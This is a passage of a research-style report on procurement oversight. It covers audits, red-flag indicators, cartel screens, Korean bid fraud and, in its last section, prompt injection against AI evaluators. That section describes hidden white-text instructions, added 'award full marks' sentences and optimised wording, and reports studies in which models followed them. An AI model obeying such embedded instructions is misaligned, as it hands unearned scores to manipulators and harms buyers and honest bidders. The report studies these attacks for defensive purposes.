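Bodies just above the cutoff reduced the share of their spending that went through auctions by 7 to 9 percentage points and raised the share spent through direct contracts by almost as much. The cutoff changed the audit decision for only about one body in six, so the effect of an audit must be larger, but the data are too noisy to estimate its size. More than half of the extra direct contracts cited an emergency, a justification officials are known to overuse.

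Competition fell, as most of the shift was from auctions with more than three bidders to direct contracts that needed only one quote. New suppliers' chance of winning a contract fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, from about 17%, and large firms and firms from other regions also lost ground. Prices rose 10% to 15% for a small group of standard products, chosen for their comparable prices and large shift to direct contracts.

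To find out why, the comptroller carried out extra audits of 105 contracts in 2015 and recorded every check:

| Average per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | About 9 | About 9 |
| Chance of a formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

Officials who held auctions made no more mistakes per check than those who signed direct contracts, but auctions gave the auditor more steps to check. The difference in the number of checks was almost the same when comparing purchases of similar size and type, and about 90% of it came from the stage at which the buyer chooses a supplier.

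The infractions mattered to the officials responsible for them. Few of the 213 who answered a survey thought demotion, dismissal or criminal penalties were very likely, but many expected a reprimand or harm to their careers. Almost three quarters considered the consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary for a year.

Gerardino and colleagues also found that neither feeling safe from another audit nor being too busy to organise auctions explains why officials shifted away from them. The audited bodies were no less likely to face another audit the next year, and an audit took a median of only five hours of an official's time. The shift had shrunk by about half by the following year, perhaps because word had reached officials elsewhere, who began to avoid auctions too.

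An audit of this kind counts recorded departures from procedure. The count rises with the number of recorded steps, whether or not the public got a good deal. An official who hands an overpriced contract to a friend may therefore have fewer infractions than one who runs an honest auction but makes a few clerical errors. Brazil's auditors treated splitting a purchase to avoid competition as a separate offence, which made it riskier for officials to escape scrutiny that way.

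Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors check only a random sample of the steps in each auction, or look harder at the reasons officials give for direct contracts. Another option is to audit direct contracts more often. Chile's comptroller made a similar change after seeing the results.

### Ukraine's published red flags

Auditors cannot visit every buyer, so many use red flags to decide where to look. In August 2017, Ukraine's online public purchasing platform, Prozorro, gained 16 automatic risk indicators, with results shown on a public website. According to Transparency International Ukraine (2017), the indicators included savings of more than 60%, suppliers with only one customer and purchases with too many lots.

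At launch, the system flagged about two thirds of the purchases by each of two nuclear power plants (884 of 1,334 and 752 of 1,143). Flagging that many purchases does little to help an auditor decide where to start.

On 30 October 2018, Ukraine's State Audit Service began checking every tender against 35 indicators, such as missed deadlines and missing signatures or documents. Tenders that trigger more indicators are more likely to be audited. Two days later, Transparency International Ukraine (2018) presented an alternative called DOZORRO, which uses machine learning. Its developer, Volodymyr Flionts, argued that once the criteria are clear, "corrupt officials easily adapt to them".

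That is plausible, since an official can easily add a signature or reduce the number of lots. But Flionts gave no data, and the 35 indicators had been running for only two days. The indicators from 2017 had been public for 14 months, long enough for officials to adapt, but the announcement contains no evidence that they did.

Researchers could document adaptation by looking for purchases that bunch just inside a threshold, such as many with savings of 59% and few with 61%. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies that found such bunching among company mergers, just below the size that attracts extra scrutiny.

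The developers of the DOZORRO software trained it by asking 20 experts whether each of about 3,500 tenders carried any risk. The experts did not see the amounts or the buyers' names. The software learned from their answers to estimate the risk in new tenders. It passed suspicious ones to civil society groups, whose verdicts went back into the model. It has no fixed formula for officials to study, and its developers expected it to adjust as new tricks appeared.

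In the beta test, the software helped identify 26% more tenders with an unfounded choice of winner, 37% more with a groundless disqualification and 298% more with collusion between bidders. The announcement also advertises "90% accuracy" without explaining what the figure measures. Since the model learned from experts' opinions, a high score might mean only that its output matched those opinions. The model also gets feedback mainly on the tenders it flags, so it may never learn to detect a trick that it misses entirely.

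The newest indicators are again simple published rules. In late 2025, the think tank StateWatch worked with Prozorro to add two that flag contract changes made after the award. One flags any contract with three or more amendments, and the other flags contracts in which officials justified at least two amendments as quality improvements.

These indicators produced 4,195 flags in their first two weeks, on contracts worth about €790 million. StateWatch also read 26 contracts signed by the agency that buys food and fuel for the armed forces. Each had at least two amendments labelled as quality improvements, but most of the changes concerned bank details, tax codes and other administrative or financial corrections. Those changes were mislabelled, but corrections of this kind are not evidence of theft.

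Both rules are also easy to avoid. An official can combine several changes into one amendment or pick a different justification. Because Prozorro publishes the contracts, researchers could check whether either practice becomes more common.

### A gap where close bids should be

Red flags for cartels raise the same problem, but economists have worked out in more detail how a cartel would respond. Competition authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain use statistical screens, which test bid data for signs of collusion. A common one flags bids that are suspiciously close together.

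Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found a different pattern in Japan, where very few losing bids were just above the winning bid. This is suspicious because a firm that wins by a wide margin every time could have charged more and still won.

Suppose a firm wins 100 first-price auctions at €1 million each, and the other bids show that it would still have won 99 of them if it had bid 2% higher. Its revenue would have been €100.98 million instead of €100 million, with one fewer job to do, so it would have earned more whatever its costs were. If each firm bids to maximize its own profit, raising its bids by 2% must therefore make it lose at least about 2% of the auctions it would have won.

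This test needs no estimate of costs and, unlike the tests used on the Turin cartels, no comparison group of similar firms. But it relies on firms having a fair idea of how their rivals bid. A newcomer that badly misjudges the competition could fail the test without colluding.

*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) uses a related test that compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. If the firms are competing, luck decides such close results, so the two groups should be alike. In Indonesia, narrow winners had much less work already under contract than narrow losers, which suggests that firms were taking turns winning. *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto) estimates from this difference that at least about 5% of the country's electronic tenders were not competitive.

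Ortner and colleagues suggest that the gap around winning bids in Japan may be an adaptation to screening. A cartel that knows authorities look for close bids can tell its members to avoid them. In about 400 auctions held by the city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, close bids and winning bids near the reserve price were both rare. This fits the theory, but the data do not show firms changing their bids after a screen came into use. Another explanation is that a go-between coordinated the bids.

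### How a screen can hold a cartel together

A badly chosen screen can do more harm than just missing a cartel. Ortner and colleagues show this with a simple model in which two firms have no costs and the reserve price is 100. Both firms bid 100 every time and a draw picks the winner, so each earns 50 per auction on average. A firm that bids 99 earns 99 once, but the other then retaliates and neither makes a profit again.

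If each firm values a profit in the next auction at 40% of the same profit today, staying in the cartel is worth 50 + 20 + 8 + ..., or about 83. Cheating is worth 99, so the firms cheat and the cartel ends.

Now suppose an authority investigates whenever the winning price suddenly jumps or drops, because that can mean a cartel has formed or collapsed. If one firm cheats, the resulting price war triggers an investigation and both firms face a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, neither dares to cheat, so the firms can use the threat of investigation to enforce their cartel and keep the price at 100.

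As a remedy, Ortner and colleagues propose "safe tests", which a firm bidding in its own interest is almost certain to pass given enough data, no matter what its rivals do. Cartel members therefore cannot use such a test to threaten a member that breaks with the cartel. They prove that safe tests barely add to what a cartel can achieve and barely harm competitive firms.

A safe test can also break up a cartel. If preparing a bid costs money, competitive firms should seldom nearly tie, because that would leave too little profit to cover the cost. An authority can therefore test for too many near-ties. To pass, the two firms have to keep their bids apart. Neither can bid above 100, so the winner must often bid lower than it otherwise would, and the cartel earns less. If the cartel was barely worth staying in, it collapses.

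The guarantee is only that a cartel cannot turn a safe test to its advantage. The cartel may still be able to pass the test, and the theory predicts that any cartel that survives will have learned to do so. A cartel that spaces its bids too widely fails the Japanese test for missing close bids, so using both tests leaves it fewer ways to space its bids without failing one.

### What firms did after learning about a screen

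The best-documented case of firms adapting to a screen comes from an experiment on Japanese construction companies. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) studied infrastructure ministry auctions. The ministry divides each bidder's quality points by its price and picks the highest result. When two bidders are nearly tied, the winner and the loser should on average have the same price.

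That can fail in a cartel. When it is a low-quality firm's turn to win, that firm needs a low price, and a high-quality member must charge much more to lose narrowly. In auctions with the paving company Nippo, narrow losers charged 3.7% more than the winner before Japan's competition authority began to investigate. After the investigation began, the gap was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

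Kawai and Nakabayashi tested just over 4,000 firms and found 1,143 that failed at least one of two versions of the test. They estimated that up to a third of the failures on the main version could be false alarms. They then inspected each firm's bids on a chart and kept 240 firms, with an estimated false alarm rate of 2% or less. In February 2019, they sent letters to 107 of the 240, randomly selecting groups of firms that often bid together. Each letter explained the test and included the firm's own results.

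| Price gap between narrow losers and winners | Before the letters | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that got a letter | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Firms that did not | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Chance alone would produce a relative fall this large only about 5% of the time. The other version of the test also moved toward passing, but the change was not statistically significant.

The buyer saw no clear benefit, as winning bids stayed at around 95% of the reserve price and the winners' quality did not clearly improve. But losing firms more often bid above the reserve price, which made their bids invalid. An invalid bid does not count as a near miss, so it cannot fail the test. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms went on colluding and hid the evidence.

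The letter told each firm how the screen worked and that someone suspected the firm, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The researchers who sent it also had no power to fine anyone. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange changed their pricing at once when newspapers reported possible collusion, so firms may behave differently when the accusation is public.

However, qualified firms that repeatedly submit hopeless bids are a well-known sign of a cartel, so the disguise that helped the firms escape one screen made them easier to catch with another.

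### Detectors trained on past cartels

Developers train a machine-learning detector on tenders that a cartel is known to have rigged and on others they believe to be honest. The detector learns which features separate the two groups, instead of starting from a theory of how honest firms bid. It can combine many weak signs that no single test would pick up.

However, the model's accuracy was measured on cartels that had been caught and that did not know about the model when they bid. If most of them submitted closely spaced bids, the model will learn to treat wide gaps as a sign of honest bidding, and might then clear the auctions in Tsuchiura.

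Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when rigging is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a detector classifies 90% of both the rigged and the honest ones correctly. It flags 45 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones, so about one flag in three is correct. If cartels then learn to disguise half of the rigged tenders it would have caught, only about one flag in five is correct, because the detector still flags the same 95 honest tenders.

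Developers can retrain the model as new cases come in, but they only learn about a new way of hiding collusion after someone has caught a cartel using it. Repeated retraining can also backfire, as it did in the simulations with Kenyan phone data.

A trained detector is not safe in Ortner and colleagues' sense either, because a firm that bids honestly cannot be sure of passing. They suggest pairing such tests with safe ones, since the combination is safe if an authority investigates only firms that fail both. An authority could therefore use a trained model to narrow thousands of firms to a short list, then investigate only those that also fail a safe test. However, any cartel able to pass either test would escape investigation.

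## Fraud cases in which secret prices, scorers or documents were corrupted

A screen for collusion in bid prices may well miss a bribed scorer, a forged reference or a firm that has seen the buyer's secret price, since that firm can win with a bid that looks ordinary. Most of the evidence on these schemes comes from prosecutors, courts and auditors, and much of it is from South Korea. Korea's government reported to the OECD in June 2026 that the national online platform, KONEPS, carried 65% of public contracts in 2024, and that other agencies' own systems brought the online share to 96%.

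### How South Korea draws its reserve price

The Supreme Court of Korea, in *2013다23617 손해배상(기)* (2016), a builder's damages suit against the state, summarised the basic rule for state contracts. The buyer sets aside bids above the reserve price, then checks whether the lowest remaining bidder can do the job. If that firm fails the check, the buyer moves on to the next lowest.

A firm can fail this check by bidding too low. *Analysis of the ordering factors influencing the awarding price ratio* defines the minimum winning rate as the lowest price, in percent, at which a firm with full marks on everything else still passes. In 2019 the Public Procurement Service (PPS), the agency that runs KONEPS, raised the rate for small purchases of goods from 80.495% to 84.245%.

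The best bid is therefore just above this floor, which depends on the reserve price. If one official set the reserve price, a firm would need to bribe only that official. Korean buyers use a draw instead. Kang and Riew (2015) explain in *Effects of the Methods for Generating and Selecting Multiple Preliminary Prices* that the buyer generates 15 preliminary prices around its own estimate, and four of them determine the reserve price. On KONEPS, each bidder picks two numbers when it submits its bid, without seeing the prices behind them, and the platform averages the four prices with the most picks.

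Suppose a buyer estimates that office furniture will cost 100 million won, and its 15 preliminary prices lie between 98 and 102 million. If the bidders draw prices of 98.5, 99.5, 100.4 and 101.2 million, the reserve price is 99.9 million and the floor is about 84.16 million. A bid of 84.17 million beats one of 84.20 million, but a bid of 84.15 million fails because it is below the floor.

Among firms that can afford to bid near the floor, chance determines the winner, and costs matter as little as they do under Morocco's reference price. But the draw protects against decoy bids. The Turin cartels could move an average with their own extreme bids, but no bid changes the 15 prices on the buyer's list, so a cheat needs either inside information or more guesses.

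Kang and Riew simulated several ways of running the draw. Taking two of the four prices from above the buyer's estimate and two from below halves the standard deviation of the reserve price. In the furniture example, it would fall from about 500,000 won to about 250,000 won. This makes the buyer's budget more predictable, but it also makes the floor more predictable.

### Stolen and leaked information

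Seoul prosecutors announced in April 2013 that hackers had taken bidding information from KONEPS users and passed it to other firms, which then won contracts (Kim, 2019, *Legal Issues in Facilitation & Fair-Use of E-Procurement System*).

Korean courts struggled to fit such conduct into existing law. In March 2014 the Supreme Court held that defendants who had tampered with a buyer's system to learn the minimum winning price were not guilty of computer fraud. The tampering had given them only information, and an official still had to check the lowest bidder before making the award. Interfering with a bid is a separate crime, but it carried at most two years in prison or a fine of 7 million won, less than the profit on many contracts.

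The E-Procurement Act, which took effect in September 2013, made it a crime to enter false information or commands into KONEPS, to falsify its records or to lend someone else the electronic certificate that a firm uses to bid. People who report violations can receive a reward. Six years later, Kim still considered the protection of bidders' information inadequate.

Insiders may be able to tamper with bids without breaking into the system. In another case from 2013, state auditors filed a complaint against two people, one employed by the contractor that maintained PPS's software for reviewing the lowest bids and the other by a construction company. They had allegedly worked together to replace electronic bid files. This account comes from Shin & Kim (2013), the law firm that defended the construction company, and it gives neither the value of the contracts nor a verdict. If the allegation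 is true, someone paid to maintain the system defeated the lock on submitted bids.

PPS handed all operation of KONEPS to private companies in 2007, then took back bidding, evaluation and security in 2015. Kim attributes the 2015 change to worries about strikes and about whether small contractors could do the work, not to the alleged file swap. The change also left fewer outsiders with access to bids.

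Nam, a former official in the computer department of South Korea's court administration, set up a company, bribed former colleagues and won their tenders. The courts sentenced Nam to four years in prison. They fined two of the bribed officials 720 million and 520 million won, and confiscated a further 350 million and 180 million won. The sentences became final in 2020, The Asia Business Daily reported that year.

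In a more recent and still unproven case, the land ministry asked police in May 2026 to investigate four officials of the Korea Expressway Corporation and the head of a company owned by an association of the corporation's retirees. The Asia Business Daily's *Highway Rest Area Bid Information Leaked?* reports that the association allegedly received details of a tender to run motorway rest areas two months before it was publicly announced. The company's bid was almost identical to the average of its competitors' bids. A single match like this could be chance, so the case will probably depend on who received which documents and when.

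### Extra entries in a draw

If luck decides the winner, a firm can improve its odds by entering more than once. With 50 equally placed bidders, each has a 2% chance. If one of them enters ten times, there are 59 bids and its chance rises to about 17%. Even two or three extra bids help, because they do not have to shift any threshold.

South Korea's national auditors warned in 2009 that KONEPS made it easy for one firm to submit several bids that appeared to come from competitors, because bidders never met the officials. The firm could do this by borrowing other firms' electronic certificates, with their consent. From April 2010, PPS required bidders to identify themselves by fingerprint.

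*나라장터부정활용원천차단∙불법입찰상시감시체제돌입* (2010), in the trade magazine 설비건설, describes another gap. A firm that had lost its licence or was serving a suspension remained eligible on KONEPS unless it reported this itself. Local governments published their penalties on their own websites or through trade associations, so buyers often could not check in time. That October, PPS added a system to block such firms before they could bid.

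Fingerprint checks stop one person from using another firm's certificate, but an owner can still register several companies, each with its own representative. In what South Koreans call swarm bidding, a parent company and its disguised affiliates all compete for the same plot of public land. The government is selling rather than buying, but an extra entry is just as useful to a bidder. An investigation by the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the competition authority, found that the practice was rampant between 2013 and 2015, according to The Asia Business Daily. In a regulatory rather than criminal decision, the KFTC fined one developer, Hoban Construction, 60.8 billion won for unfair dealings within its group. The land minister then announced an investigation of all winners since 2013.

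In 2024 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a two-year prison sentence for a Daejeon city official, The Asia Business Daily reported. The official had bid in the names of people from a protected group to get the priority the rules gave them.

### "Bomb" scores

South Korean buyers choose construction supervisors, who check that builders follow the plans, partly on a panel's scores. In April 2024 prosecutors indicted a public official and two professors who had sat on such panels for the state housing company, LH. According to The Asia Business Daily's *‘Bomb Score’ in Competing Consortium... 50 Million KRW Bribe from Audit Firm*, supervision firms allegedly asked them to give one consortium the highest score and its rival the lowest, known as a "bomb". The alleged bribes totaled 50 million won, part of it paid after the evaluation. Prosecutors said about ten judges had taken money or goods,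 and that some firms offered more if the judge also gave a competitor the lowest score.

The arithmetic of averages explains why a bomb is worth paying for. Suppose five honest judges would all give firm A 86 points and firm B 84. B bribes one judge to raise its own score to 90. B's average rises only to 85.2, and A still wins. If the same judge also cuts A's score to 60, B wins easily:

| Panel of five | A's average | B's average | Winner |
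|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 86.0 | 84.0 | A |
| One judge bribed | 80.8 | 85.2 | B |
| One bribed, each firm's highest and lowest scores dropped | 86.0 | 84.0 | A |
| Two bribed, highest and lowest scores dropped | 77.3 | 86.0 | B |

Dropping the extreme scores forces B to bribe a second judge. If the buyer used the median score, B would have to bribe three. Each extra bribe costs money and adds a person who might confess. A simple change in how the buyer combines the scores can therefore make bribery harder, though no such rule helps if most of the judges will take bribes.

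An honest panel would not have solved the whole problem either, because when firms agree in advance who should win, the chosen firm can win even if the panel scores accurately. In April 2025 the KFTC fined 20 architectural firms a total of 23.7 billion won (about $16 million) for rigging bids for LH and PPS supervision contracts over three years, according to MLex's *South Korean architectural firms fined $16 million for bid rigging* (2025).

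It is fairer to compare an AI evaluator with these cases than with a panel of incorruptible experts. Nobody can pay a model to give a rival a very low score, which is part of the appeal of procurement AI in countries such as Albania. But the people who choose the model and write its instructions can still take bribes. Bidders could also exploit a weakness in a model in every tender that uses it, whereas a bribe buys one judge in one tender.

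### Forged documents

An honest scorer will still reward a false document that looks real. The Daegu District Court gave the head of an eyeglass manufacturer a suspended prison sentence for submitting false delivery records in a bid for a military contract, according to Jucheol In's *CEO of Defense Project Bidder Fined 8 Billion Won for Falsifying Performance*. (The 8 billion won in the title is the value of the project, not a fine.) The buyer had treated past deliveries as evidence that the firm could do the work.

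KONEPS partly addresses forgery by collecting business registrations and tax certificates directly from a government database, and firms' past performance from industry associations, instead of from bidders. To falsify a record, a bidder would have to corrupt the database or the organisation that supplies the record. That is harder than altering a file, but the buyer has to trust all of these organisations.

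In 2026, American officials dealt with altered financial statements in a dispute over a contract already under way. Venergy, a construction management company, had appealed when the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) terminated its contract, and later claimed about $4.23 million for delays. It submitted audited accounts to support the claim, but a VA damages expert could not reconcile them with information the department already had. The VA alleged that someone had placed white boxes over lists of the company's contracts and earnings in three years' statements.

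The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears such disputes, concluded that the VA would have faced a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million if it had not noticed. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that the board dismissed the whole $4.23 million claim as a sanction. The appeal against the termination remains open, as does the government's demand for about $1.84 million.

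The board found that the documents had been manipulated, but the use of AI is only a possibility. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who was a proponent of the AI chatbot Grok had access to the executive's PDF software. The executive did not know whether that person had altered anything, and the company had not asked. Covering part of a page with a white box does not require AI, so the case provides little evidence of how well AI can forge documents.

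Rejecting the whole claim may deter others more than ordering the company to correct its figures would. If the other $3.1 million of the claim was sound, the company stood to gain $1.1 million by cheating and lost $3.1 million when the board rejected the claim. With those amounts, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 26%. If the board had removed only the inflated part, getting caught would have cost the company nothing.

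Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Nextgov/FCW that detecting AI-driven fraud now depends on whistleblowers or on forgeries bad enough for a person to notice. In the Venergy case, the VA also had older records to compare, which the expert would not have had for a new bidder.

### How these schemes came to light

These records cover only detected schemes, so they cannot show which method is most common. In the court administration case, a participant, Lee, reported the scheme to the media and others, and received a suspended sentence. The KFTC encourages participants to come forward by sparing the first cartel member to confess from fines and criminal referral. Schemes with a dissatisfied participant are therefore probably over-represented among known cases. An official who leaks a price to just one firm, and is well paid for it, may never be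 detected.

Screening software has led to few cases. Since 2006 the KFTC has run a program that gives tenders a risk score based on the winning price, the number of bidders and any restrictions on who may bid. Kim cites a member of parliament's figures showing that it flagged 10,036 suspicious cases between 2006 and 2017, of which the KFTC investigated three. The KFTC detected 327 bid-rigging cases in total between 2009 and 2017, so the program led to at most about 1% of them. It has done somewhat better since, with ten cases in the past eight years, according to Korea's 2026 note. An upgrade planned for 2026 would add data on each round of bidding and on firms that often bid together.

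A random reserve price helps investigators by letting them calculate how often an honest firm should win. If a firm enters 20 tenders with a 1% chance in each, its chance of winning five or more by luck is only about 1 in 700,000. KONEPS had about 379,000 registered suppliers in 2017, so a record like that would justify a closer look. But someone with access to the secret prices could spread the wins across many firms so that each firm's record looked like ordinary luck.

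## Tests and field measurements of attempts to steer AI evaluators

A bidder can try to raise its score from an AI evaluator by writing instructions into its bid. This doesn't work on a price formula, which accepts only a number. Suppose the town in the school-cleaning tender has an AI evaluator score the quality part. The software combines the town's instructions and scoring guide with firm B's cleaning plan into one text, called a prompt, and a language model produces a score from it. If the plan includes a sentence saying to award full marks, the model may follow it as though the town had written it.

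Developers train models to treat instructions and submitted material differently, and the software can mark where B's text begins and ends. But the model still reads everything as one stream of words, so it isn't guaranteed to keep the two apart.

Bidders can try to steer an AI evaluator in several ways. A hidden instruction to give a certain score can be written in white letters on a white page or in type too small to see. Software that extracts the file's text passes the instruction to the model, but a person who opens the file doesn't see it. Hidden keywords are concealed in the same way but contain no instruction. A firm might, for example, list certificates it does not hold. Optimised wording comes from a search program that keeps changing a phrase until a particular model's score goes up, and the result may make no sense to a person. Visible persuasion is text that anyone can read,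 written in whatever style scores best or backed by false claims. It is the hardest to forbid because there is no clear line between it and ordinary bid writing.

### One or two added sentences

The simplest test is to score a document, add a sentence and score it again. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, using 100 essays that Estonian ninth-graders had written in a trial exam. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, graded each essay on nine criteria worth up to three points each. The researchers then added a final sentence to each essay, telling the grader to award the maximum. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains from 2 to 16.

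GPT-4.1 gave all the ninth-grade essays an average of about 17.8 points without the added sentence, so the sentence produced roughly 70% of the largest possible gain. Karjus and colleagues say their analysis was not systematic, and their prompt had no protection, so the result shows only what can happen to a careless buyer.

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, gives a similar picture. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, imitated a lazy reviewer who hands a paper to a model and copies out the answer. The test covered ten models and 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers as they were, then with two sentences that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and then with two that did the opposite. The table shows the share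 of papers that got a favourable rating from four of the models:

| Model | Nothing added | Praise added | Criticism added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Human reviewers had rated 43% of these papers favourably. Gemini and Mistral approved nearly all of them even without the added text, so praise could hardly raise their ratings, but the last column shows how easily two sentences overrode those ratings. Llama 3.1 and two other models barely reacted to the added text, but they also did not follow the rating scale for more than half of the papers. They probably resisted the text because they were bad at following instructions in general.

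A bidder cannot normally insert criticism into a rival's bid. But if the buyer has a model compare several bids in one prompt, a bidder could use its own bid to criticize a rival's. This could lower the rival's score, as with the "bomb" scores that South Korean firms allegedly paid judges to give.

### Attackers who can try again

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested newer models on tasks closer to procurement. They built 21 scenarios in which one model tries to manipulate another doing a routine job. In the vendor-assessment scenario, the attacker writes one answer on a supplier's questionnaire and succeeds if the supplier's security score reaches 70. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts and sees each reply before trying again, while the target model starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

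Three models played both roles, and each attacked each of the three five times per scenario:

| Job of the model under attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a vendor | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Accept or reject a research paper | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Review an expense claim | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Draft replies to support tickets | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
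| All 21 scenarios | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Fifteen attacks are too few to show that a model is safe. If one attack in five succeeded against a model, all 15 would still fail about once in 28 runs. The evidence is better for the research-paper scenario, because Jain and colleagues later ran 60 attacks on each model, with Opus as the attacker each time. None of the attacks succeeded against Opus, one succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 47 succeeded against Gemini. In one earlier attack on this scenario, Gemini accepted a forged update to the reviewers' scores that the attacker had put in the authors' reply.

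None of the three models resisted attacks best in every scenario. In a scenario where the model had to keep an earlier user's password secret, Opus failed in 38 of 60 attacks, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. A buyer therefore has to test a model on the job it will do and cannot rely on its average resistance.

It is harder to say how much resistance has improved. Counting only the attacker's first attempt, success rates across the 21 scenarios were 0%, 0% and 1%, far lower than in Keuper's 2025 test. Much of that drop must come from differences between the tests, because both included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two sentences were enough to control its ratings in Keuper's test, while first attempts almost never worked on it in the 21 scenarios. The better evidence of improvement is that two newer models resisted vendor and paper attacks that often worked on Gemini, though the models come from different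 developers.

Some newer models can also be steered. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the prompt had no protection, three of the four often followed instructions embedded in a résumé.

### Attacks on AI judges in general

Most research on attacking AI judges, which are models that evaluate text, concerns the outputs of other AI systems rather than bids or job applications. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI judges and security, including several that measured attacks.

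Simple attacks often worked. In one study, plain instructions to override the task worked better than a more complicated technique. Average success rates across the study's attacks were 50–68% against open-weight models and 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models in 2024. In another study, a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase could make models accept wrong answers as correct, with rates reaching 80% or more.

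Optimised wording worked even better, and one method succeeded 89–99% of the time. An attacker did not always need access to the judge, because phrases of about four words, found using a small free model, also raised the scores that larger models gave. These studies mostly tested models that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about judges in use today.

The survey also describes an attack that needs no access to the submitted documents. An insider makes small edits to the judge's scoring guide. These lower the judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% in a chosen area, while it still performs well on the standard checks. Independent evaluators rated the edited guides better than the originals. Like the tailored criteria in Guangdong, such a guide misleads a scorer that follows it faithfully.

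### Hidden text in 197,000 résumés

Laboratory tests cannot show how many applicants try this. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden text in 196,682 real résumés held by the recruitment software company hireEZ. About 83,000 came from a tool that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' application systems and went back to 2019.

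The detector first uses a program to look for text that a person would not notice, such as text that is smaller than about four points, is almost the same colour as the background, or barely shows when the software draws the page. A language model then classifies each suspicious passage as an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a fragment left over from a template.

To check the results, Zhang and colleagues ran a second detector on part of the collection. It compares a picture of each page with the extracted text and reports anything that appears only in the text. They also read samples by hand:

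| Verdict of the two detectors | Résumés | Checked by hand | Contained deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The researchers estimate from these checks that 86% of the first detector's flags and 93% of the second's were correct. They used the first for the whole collection because it costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, less than 1% of what the second costs.

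It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound, but correcting for false alarms alone would lower it to about 0.9%. Missed cases would raise the estimate, but the hand check reveals little about how many there were. It found no hidden text in 100 résumés, which is compatible with hidden text in up to 3% of the 61,151 that passed, more than twice as many as the detectors found.

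In the employers' data, the share of résumés with hidden text was 0.6–0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article about the study, reports that the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. In the matching tool, their share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over the same months. If both figures are right, the total number of résumés grew about tenfold, and applicants became less likely to hide text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants grew more cautious as employers learned about the trick.

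More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no explicit instruction. Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, and some copied in the requirements from the job advertisement. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions to the model. Hidden keywords were already common in 2019, when applicants aimed them at ordinary keyword search, so much of what the study counts does not depend on language models. Zhang and colleagues found no optimised wording.

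They suggest that applicants prefer keywords to instructions because keywords are more reliable. Many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. An instruction may get lost in that step, while a hidden skill ends up in the right field.

Nobody knows whether the hidden text worked. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and according to Kingery, the researchers chose for ethical reasons not to test the text on hiring systems. Some applicants may have downloaded a template without knowing it contained the text.

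The 1% rate may not carry over to tenders. A recruiter may receive thousands of résumés for a job, while a town may get five bids and have someone read each one. A firm caught hiding text could also lose its access to public contracts. But a contract may be worth far more than a job interview.

### Research papers and court filings

Hidden instructions have also turned up in research papers. Keuper describes a 2025 analysis by Lin that found many papers with concealed instructions to give a positive review. Some commentators defend these as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. This defense is partly reasonable, since the text affects only reviewers who give the paper to a model, but the instructions call for praise rather than an honest review. ICLR banned the practice for its 2026 conference.

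In Brazil, a court fined two lawyers who had put white text on a petition's white background, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*. The text told the court's AI systems to review the petition without challenging it. In the Connecticut case Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, a litigant without a lawyer hid text in a filing telling any AI that read it to favour the litigant's side. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* reports that a person noticed something odd about the document and looked more closely. Judge Walter Spader compared the text to a private message to the court that the other side cannot see, which is improper in American litigation.

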